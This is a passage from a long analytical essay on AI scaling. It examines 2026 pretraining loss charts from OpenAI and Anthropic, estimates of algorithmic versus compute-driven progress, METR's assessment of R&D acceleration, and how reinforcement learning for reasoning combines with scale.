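The losses also give a rough check on whether returns to scaling had fallen by GPT-4.5. Under the Chinchilla law, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. OpenAI's internal model later reached 0.732, so at least 0.18 of GPT-4's loss was reducible, and ten times the compute should have lowered it by at least 0.05. GPT-4.5 lowered it by only about 0.03, which is some evidence that it fell short even at predicting text. But the law was fitted to general text, and loss on OpenAI's code may behave differently. The estimate that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute also comes from outside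 OpenAI.

### Abilities at each level of loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, links abilities to the levels of loss at which they appeared. At a loss of about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and at about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more of these between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

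Pachocki's best example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and he writes that groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The kind of test stayed the same, so the timing suggests that better pretraining contributed. But Pachocki doesn't say how post-training changed at the same time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from the lower loss. thezvi similarly objects that although the two trends obviously go together, nearly everything about the models improves over time.

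Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after seeing both, and he acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The pairings would be much stronger evidence if he correctly predicted the loss at which a new model would acquire a particular ability.

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, but they score 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses loss as a measure of progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to provide "a lower bound on model capabilities but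 not an upper bound." In other words, a low loss is a sign of a capable model, but a model with a higher loss may be just as capable after more reinforcement learning.

### The break in February 2026

METR analyzed OpenAI's chart two days after it appeared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses, plotted against each model's release date, and leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

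The older rate of 0.022 a year is an average of two very different periods. At that rate, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between the end of 2022 and February 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by about 0.08, but over the two years from GPT-4 to o3 it fell by less than 0.01. So OpenAI's base models improved quickly, then hardly at all on this measure, then quickly again. "Seven times faster" fairly describes the fitted lines, but it could give the impression that steady progress suddenly accelerated.

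The newer rate is based on only a few models released over about nine months. 机器之心 reports that METR estimates the acceleration at roughly four to ten times. A single improvement that OpenAI had held back for one model could also look like rapid progress over so short a period. But the loss fell more than once, from near 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to near 0.82 for GPT-5.6 Sol and then to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

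If the loss kept falling at 0.156 a year from Astra's level, OpenAI's released models would reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 five or six months later, in the spring of 2027. At the older rate, they would take about three years. Even a small error in the recent slope therefore greatly changes any forecast based on it.

METR found, and 机器之心 also reports, that overall ability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index didn't accelerate as much as the improvement in loss. This is possibly because reasoning training supplied most of the gains in 2024 and 2025, while pretraining supplied more of them in 2026. The index could then rise at a similar rate in both periods even though the loss trends were very different.

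### What could distort the chart

GPT-4o's tokenizer has about 200,000 entries, roughly twice as many as GPT-4's, so it usually cuts text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the chart understates the progress from GPT-4 to later models. If the new tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss in the new units would be about 0.94. That could be enough to explain why GPT-4.5 seemed to fall short of the Chinchilla law. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain the steep drop of 2026.

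The test set is also small, so a few unusual files could make up a large share of it, and the results might not hold for other code. Random error matters less when comparing the models, because they all predicted the same files and an unusually difficult file would raise every model's loss.

A more serious limitation is that the test contains only code. A developer who puts more code into the training data will get a lower loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at anything else. Raschka gives the choice of how much code to include in the training data as an example of the unglamorous work behind recent gains. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data made their loss on code a poor guide to their general abilities. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of the later models if OpenAI raised the share of code over time.

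Training choices can also shift the loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several that would make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, including a different learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some tokens that occur there. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did anything like this, but a company might change its training objective for good reasons and change the loss unintentionally.

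Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi, who reports this, thinks it possible but unlikely. A result from Microsoft makes it somewhat less likely. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its own MAI-2 Base on the same test set and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer. So a second developer had trained a model that predicts OpenAI's code much better than GPT-4.5 did, which is hard to explain by a change in OpenAI's records or training. However, Microsoft's result doesn't confirm the losses of the older models, which determine how flat the earlier part of the chart is.

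Most comparisons between companies will be harder. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the loss by the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens. That would remove the effect of the tokenizer but not of different training data, which OpenAI lists as a drawback of its own proposal.

OpenAI also admits that it doesn't know the irreducible loss of its code. The internal model's loss of 0.732 shows only that the irreducible loss must be lower than that. This makes it very hard to translate the improvement since GPT-4 into an amount of scaling. The last column of the table assumes that OpenAI kept GPT-4's recipe and that the reducible loss on its code falls with compute at the rate in the Chinchilla law.

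| Assumed irreducible loss | Share of GPT-4's reducible loss that GPT-6.2 Astra removed | Increase in compute needed with an unchanged recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 36% | 19 times |
| 0.6 | 48% | 70 times |
| 0.7 | 71% | 3,000 times |

The same fall in loss could thus correspond to a modest scale-up or an enormous one. Pachocki expects the apparent progress to slow as models approach the irreducible loss, while each small reduction brings a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, but his view would be hard to test. Nobody knows what the irreducible loss is, so if the loss began to fall more slowly, he could say that the models were close to it.

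### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own losses on December 4, which gives an independent check on whether base models were still improving. Kaplan measured them on different data and in different units, so only the shape of the curve is comparable with OpenAI's. 机器之心 lists these values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
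| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The outlet's figures show a much smaller change than OpenAI's, though the outlet describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to the internal model. The later rate is about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. Even that overstates the acceleration, because the chart plots the internal model before its release and the other models at theirs.

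Anthropic's curve therefore supports the claim that pretraining was still improving, but not that there was a sudden change in trend across the industry. OpenAI may have put less effort into lowering the loss for a few years and then returned to it. This is compatible with OpenAI's own explanation in a footnote, which attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems doing some of the research.

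Anthropic's figures also include a rare comparison between models of different sizes from the same period. The company put four new models through post-training together, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists them from smallest to largest: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos. Fable's loss is 0.006 lower than Opus 5.5's, and it scores 179.4 on the company's index, compared with 177.4 for Opus. Outsiders don't know how much larger Fable is, so they can't tell whether these small gains fall short of what the scaling laws would predict or roughly match it.

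### Dates do not show what size contributed

Both companies' charts have dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka takes OpenAI's as evidence that pretraining hasn't reached a plateau, but he would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. A later model may have a lower loss because of a larger training run, better data or a better architecture. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small experiments that better data alone made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025.

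On the day Kaplan's post appeared, Sam McCandlish, a fellow Anthropic co-founder who worked with him on the 2020 scaling laws, wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the company's training runs use. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable available, and many took far less. 10²⁶ FLOP is under half the estimate for GPT-4.5, which came out a year or more earlier. McCandlish didn't say which models were the exceptions, so Fable and Mythos may have used more.

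If McCandlish is right, Anthropic's best models improved greatly without the enormous training runs people had expected. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most recent progress, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Anthropic still needs a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which the figure for one training run doesn't include.

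The falling losses are therefore evidence that base models were still getting better at predicting text and code in late 2026. They can't establish that larger runs caused the improvement, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that much of it had other causes. The gains claim could still be true, because it concerns what would happen if a company kept its recipe and trained a much larger model. If many of the best recipes of 2026 had only been used below 10²⁶ FLOP, nobody had yet seen how they would perform with a hundred times that much compute.

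## How much of the progress comes from scale rather than data and method

Between 2020 and 2026, developers enlarged their training runs while also changing their data and methods. To separate the two contributions, researchers work out how much extra compute would give the same improvement as better data and methods.

### Effective compute

To measure the efficiency gain from a new training recipe, researchers train a model with it, measure the model's loss, and use the old recipe's scaling law to calculate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. The efficiency gain is that figure divided by the compute they actually used. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date.

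Suppose a company's old recipe gives a reducible loss of 0.200 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and this falls with compute at the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154. (The losses are invented.) At the same compute, a new recipe gives 0.156. To match it, the old recipe would need (0.200 / 0.156)^(1/0.154) times the compute, or about five times. The company then uses the new recipe for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP:

- **Scale factor:** 10²⁵ / 10²⁴ = 10
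- **Recipe factor:** 5
- **Effective compute:** 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 50 times the old run

Scale contributed a factor of 10 and the recipe a factor of 5. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the progress are proportional to their logarithms. The base-10 logarithms are 1 and 0.70, so scale accounts for 59% of the progress and the recipe for 41%.

A 22% reduction in the reducible loss corresponds to a fivefold gain because the curve is shallow. For the same reason, the estimated gain is sensitive to the slope. With an exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.154, the same two losses would imply an eightfold gain.

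*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how much scale and better algorithms each contributed to progress, using more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 measured on two standard collections of text. It estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given performance every eight to nine months. Even so, it attributes 60–95% of the improvement to larger scale and the rest to better algorithms. It divides the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

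Scale's share of the progress depends on the period. GPT-4's estimated compute was about 80 times GPT-3's. Over the three years between them, the paper's rate would give a recipe factor of 16 to 23, so scale would account for about 60% of the progress. A 2026 model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP used only about four times GPT-4's compute. If recipes kept improving at the paper's rate, scale would account for about a third of the progress since GPT-4. By McCandlish's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These are rough figures for pretraining alone, and nobody has established that the paper's rate still held in 2026.

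### Six years of recipes and datasets

Patel and Han tried to split the recipe's contribution further, into data and everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published open model recipe and a public collection of text. The model recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in features such as architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on the whole web, with trained classifiers selecting the most useful pages.

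The researchers trained models with combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by benchmark scores rather than loss, because some datasets are easier to predict than others. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce the noise.

Patel and Han found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and better models as much as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data accounts for nearly two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. The gains seemed largely independent. A formula that added an effect for the data to an effect for the model explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better dataset helped old and new models by similar amounts.

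A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses one ten-millionth of the compute of a run of 10²⁶. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, the smaller run would train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so every poor page displaces something useful, while a large one can absorb far more text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat dozens of times.

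Dataset size, however, is a reason to expect data's advantage to be bigger at the frontier. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough for a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the 2019 data's small size doesn't hurt it in the experiment. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the same ratio needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 200 passes through OpenWebText. At that size, the newer collections would be worth much more than 12 times the compute simply because they are larger. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether data's advantage at the frontier is bigger or smaller than it was in these runs.

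Patel and Han's use of small runs probably understates the value of model improvements. They point out that much architecture research has gone into removing obstacles to large runs, such as gradients that explode or vanish and chips that run out of memory. These problems would hardly have arisen in their small runs, so an invention that makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP possible at all might show no efficiency gain at 10¹⁹.

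### Gains that grow with size

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much a set of innovations improved on the LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before the transformer. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations it tested gave a total gain of only 7.9 times. By comparison, halving the compute needed for the same performance every eight or nine months would give a gain of at least 10,000 times over a decade.

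Much of that discrepancy could come from scale. The transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute than the LSTM's, so the gap widens as runs grow. The researchers extended their measured slopes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for 2023, and estimated that switching from the LSTM to the 2020 transformer alone was equivalent to using 352 times the compute. Because this is a long extrapolation, even a small error in either slope would change the figure greatly.

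The 352-fold efficiency gain required both the transformer and greater scale, so it can't be credited to the method alone. At small scale the transformer was a modest improvement over the LSTM, and scaling the LSTM would have brought slower progress. The Shapley method splits such joint gains between scale and algorithms by one convention, and another would give different shares.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also finds that two changes account for most of the algorithmic progress it measured. At 2023 compute budgets, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from developers moving from the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to that of the Chinchilla paper, which changed only how they divided compute between parameters and tokens. The paper counts this second change as algorithmic progress, but it could equally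 count as learning to scale properly.

### A claimed fifty-fold saving

The largest recent claim of improved training efficiency comes from Magic, a company that builds coding models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The run used about half of GPT-3's training compute and cost roughly $0.5 million. A run ten times larger did better than every open base model Magic tested.

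Magic measured loss in bits per byte and fitted a scaling law to its own runs. It found its recipe 48 times as efficient as DeepSeek's on private code and 45 times as efficient on recent research papers. The company removed test documents that closely matched its training data and had an outside firm check the losses of the open models. Magic's post doesn't mention a similar check of its own model.

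The multiplier varies widely by subject. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is 120 for computer science papers but only 21 for mathematics papers. Magic openly favors software and AI research in its training data and gives less weight to local news, sports and facts about notable people. Some of the efficiency gain on code therefore comes from devoting less of the training run to other subjects, which a general-purpose developer might not want to copy.

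DeepSeek also may not have been trying to minimize training compute. Magic's figures imply that V4 Pro took roughly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens, so the formula C = 6ND gives about 40 billion active parameters, or about 800 tokens per active parameter. A model with fewer parameters trained on more tokens needs less compute to run. But by the corrected Chinchilla constants, a larger model trained on less data would have reached the same loss with about a third of the training compute. The Chinchilla law describes dense models, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that perhaps a factor of three in the fiftyfold saving comes from a different balance of parameters and tokens.

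The remaining gain would still be large. Magic attributes it to dozens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied. Magic also found that many ideas that improve tiny models don't improve big ones, which is another reason to be cautious about experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Estimate | What it compares | Size of run | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
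| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published models, 2012–2023 | Many sizes | 2.5 to 2.8 times a year |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | LSTM with all tested innovations | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 times |
| The same paper | LSTM with the 2020 transformer | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, extrapolated | 352 times |
| Patel and Han | Open recipes and data, 2019 and 2025 | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 12.0 times for data, 3.7 for models |
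| Magic | Its recipe with DeepSeek V4 Pro's | About 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 50 times |

The estimates differ mainly because they compare different things. Patel and Han's total of 44 times over six years is about 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.5 to 2.8 in the 2024 paper. Patel and Han tested small models on easy questions, while the 2024 paper covers an earlier period that includes the arrival of the transformer. Magic's figure isn't a rate of progress, because it compares two developers at about the same time.

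### What METR found at Anthropic

The companies have much better data on this question, and METR has seen some of it. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and historical data on efficiency. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

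thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment is that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute.

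Compute may still account for much of the progress, because METR was explaining why progress sped up. A factor that grows steadily can supply a large part of progress without causing any of the speedup. In the invented figures below, growth in training compute adds six points a year to a model's score in both periods.

| Source of the improvement | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|
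| Growth in training compute | 6 | 6 |
| Everything else | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 10 | 19 |

Progress is 1.9 times as fast in the second period, and none of the acceleration comes from compute. Compute still supplies almost a third of the progress, down from more than half. Other figures would fit METR's finding equally well, including some in which compute contributes very little. The finding narrows the possible causes of the acceleration but doesn't show how much of the total progress came from scale.

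Toby Ord has argued that scale may also explain part of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, a host at 80,000 Hours, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which would bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

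Ord and METR could both be partly right. Companies enlarge their training runs in steps, so an unusually large run can fall in the later period even if compute grew no faster over several years. If its size did cause a jump in Mythos's capabilities, that would be only modest support for the claim that scaling still has large gains ahead, because Mythos presumably also had a newer training recipe and Anthropic hasn't published the size of the run.

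Another explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, where nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. He asks whether the acceleration METR measured is the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, appearing later at Anthropic. If so, much of the acceleration would come from a method OpenAI had already used.

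Comparisons with other companies are compatible with this view. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

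METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Tadepalli (2026), an economist, puts AI's share below half in his reply, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would also have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If both inputs grow in the same proportion, compute accounts for 45% of the resulting growth.

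This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because most experiments are separate from the run that produces the final model. A company might therefore need far more chips every year even if its largest pretraining run stayed the same size. Rising compute budgets, and the better training recipes they produce, would then be weak evidence of how much a larger run adds.

### What should count as scaling

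Researchers can measure how much each factor contributes to progress, but they still have to decide which factors count as scaling. If scaling includes every improvement to data and method, maximalism is little more than the claim that AI will reach human level if developers keep improving it. A definition that excludes those improvements makes past progress evidence against maximalism, since developers did more than enlarge GPT-3 to produce the models of 2026.

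The strict rule is the right one for the gains claim, because that claim is a forecast about a larger run with the same recipe. Under that rule, Magic's fiftyfold saving, however useful, is not evidence for the claim.

Maximalism needs a different test. The two sides would agree on a reference training recipe from a specific date and on the most compute and data anyone could obtain. A later improvement is compatible with maximalism if the reference recipe, competently tuned, could have matched the result within those limits. If it couldn't, and human-level AI requires that result, the improvement is a new idea of the kind maximalists said nobody would need.

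Researchers could apply this test by measuring the efficiency gain at several sizes. If the gain stays at five times, the old recipe can match the new one with five times the compute, but if the gain grows with the size of the run, the old recipe needs an ever larger multiple. By the extrapolation from the LSTM results, an LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a 2023 run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is well below the estimate for GPT-4. Matching GPT-4 itself would take at least 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, far more than the estimate for any run described so far. Someone who believed in 2016 that LSTMs would suffice would therefore have needed much more compute than the small experiments suggested.

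Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts designs, probably pass this test if the reference recipe is GPT-3's. They let a developer store more knowledge for the same compute per token. If a sparse model matches a dense one with a quarter of the compute at every size tested, a maximalist can fairly say that the dense model would reach the same performance with four times the compute. The conclusion would change if the sparse model's advantage kept growing with size, as the transformer's seems to have done.

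Gains from synthetic data can count as gains from scale or from data. If a developer uses a model to rewrite web pages more clearly, and this only helps the next model learn the same material sooner, extra compute could probably have replaced the rewriting. But under the published Chinchilla constants, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens can't get below a loss of about 1.85, even with unlimited parameters. If synthetic examples bring the loss on the same test below that level, and no more human text is available, no amount of compute would let the old recipe match the result. This is most likely with worked solutions to problems that people have rarely written about. A maximalist could still include generating such data in the reference recipe, but would have to do so in advance.

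A new optimizer that reaches the same loss in half as many steps at every size halves the compute needed, which is consistent with maximalism. But if the old optimizer becomes unstable above a certain size, its runs fail no matter how much is spent on them, and the new optimizer may be necessary. Researchers would first have to rule out bad settings and bugs. Magic's early attempts to scale up also kept failing, and the company attributes its recovery partly to fixing bugs and finding the right rules for adjusting settings with size. Such fixes are part of tuning the old recipe competently, so they wouldn't count against maximalism.

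## Whether a further advance adds to what scaling delivers

The argument's last premise is that a new method will add to what scaling delivers. The clearest past example is the reasoning model, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

### How a model learns to reason

A simple version of reinforcement learning for reasoning works like this:

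1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, say eight, and reasons step by step in each.
3. The checker scores every attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program compares each attempt with the average score of the eight. It makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.
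5. The updated model writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. These differences set the direction and strength of the adjustment. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

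The model can learn to reason well without being shown examples of good reasoning. Attempts in which it checks a step or tries a different approach succeed more often, so it learns to do both more often, and its answers get longer. When DeepSeek trained R1, answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps.

This was an advance in method, because a larger pretraining run would still have rewarded only the prediction of existing text. It also took little extra compute. The data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* list an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴, or 18% more, for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. At the Chinchilla exponent, 18% more pretraining compute would lower the reducible loss by only 2.5%. Yet R1 could complete 27-minute tasks half the time, compared with 18-minute tasks for V3, although the error ranges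 overlap widely. OpenAI's o1 and o3 also scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss.

### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

A reasoning model might beat its base model because it reasons better or because it reasons for longer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord separates the two effects for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He assumes that its base model is the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet known as Sonnet 3.6.

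Ord plots the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it writes, on a logarithmic axis, and gets a nearly straight line. The base model falls slightly below it. The vertical gap is the improvement from the training at equal answer length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing longer answers. He does this for MATH level 5 (hard competition problems), GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice mathematics contest).

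| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the improvement to training and half to longer reasoning. They compared the base model with the reasoning model with its thinking turned off. The reasoning model still wrote about twice as many tokens, so their figure for training included some of the improvement from longer reasoning. Ord's method corrects for this, but it covers only one pair of models from one company.

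His percentages may understate the new method's contribution, because by his own account the training taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long. If the base model would have gained nothing from extra length, then on MATH level 5 training alone adds 6 points, and training and length together add 34. The Shapley method averages each factor's contribution over the order in which the two are added, which gives training (6 + 34) / 2 = 20 points and length (0 + 28) / 2 = 14. The new method's share of the gain is therefore 18% if it is credited only with what training adds alone, and 59% if it is credited with the Shapley average.

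Ord's split is more useful as a guide to cost, because a company pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model.

### Whether the cost limits the advance

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks Ord's argument conflates two reasons for rising costs. Redwood's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now do longer jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them. Suppose a person charges $50 an hour. If one model does a one-hour job for $5 and its successor does a two-hour job for $10, the bill has doubled but is still 10% of what the person would charge. Redwood counts an improvement as inference scaling only if that percentage rises.

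Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came without a rise in cost relative to human labor, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in its post use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it. Ord had considered the same possibility: if task lengths and costs both triple each year, AI stays equally competitive with human labor. In the comments on Redwood's post, he replied that some of OpenAI's newer models did not beat the older ones at every budget on METR's tasks, and that the most economical operating point could be getting more expensive even per hour of human work. The response was that METR's figures for low budgets come from cutting runs off early, and that an agent that knew it had a small budget might do better. The available data therefore didn't show how much of the progress in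 2025 depended on higher relative costs.

The cost of matching a model's ability also falls after its release, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

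A harder limit might come from reinforcement learning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts of o1's performance on AIME, a mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

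The gains from scaling reinforcement learning can be compared with those from scaling pretraining. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 10^1.4, or 25, times the inference compute to make up for it. A hundredfold increase in training compute is therefore equivalent to about 630 times the inference compute, which by Ord's rule is equivalent to about 400,000 times the reinforcement learning. Ord's own estimate is roughly a million times.

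One explanation for such poor returns is that a long answer receives only one grade, whereas pretraining gives the model something to learn from every token. But a forum commentator pointed out to Ord that a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve sideways. The curve becomes shallower only if the information per unit of compute keeps shrinking as training continues, which could happen if answers get longer. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps, which would halve the slope. The commentator expected the true penalty to be smaller than Ord estimated.

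Epoch AI also doubts Ord's 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts have few points. In smaller experiments, one reinforcement learning algorithm had more than twice the slope of another. If such an improvement carried over to the largest models, the figure would fall to about 100.

### Three ways to combine with scale

An advance that "adds" to scale could combine with it in more than one way. The invented scores below are for a small and a large model, each with an old and a new method.

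| | Small, old method | Large, old method | Small, new method | Large, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method multiplies the gain (task length) | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The method adds to the gain (test score) | 40 points | 50 points | 55 points | 65 points |

In the multiplying case, the larger model gains 10 minutes under the old method and 30 under the new one. In the adding case, it gains 10 points under either method. Gains can also overlap, for example if the new method mostly corrects mistakes that a larger model wouldn't have made.

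An advance can also replace scaling for a time, as reasoning seems to have done at OpenAI for much of 2024 and 2025. Suppose a company's pretraining uses 1 unit of compute, and each tenfold increase in its reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain.

| Compute for reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
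| 10 | 11 | 450% |

The step from 0.01 to 0.1 adds very little to the total training cost, so the company has little reason to build a larger base model first. The step from 1 to 10 brings the same gain but raises the total cost to 5.5 times what it was, so a larger pretraining run may be a better use of the money. Ord warned in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to the end of the cheap steps.

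A company that switches this way gets the two gains one after the other, so a forecast that puts both in the same year would be too high.

### Whether reinforcement learning needs a strong base model

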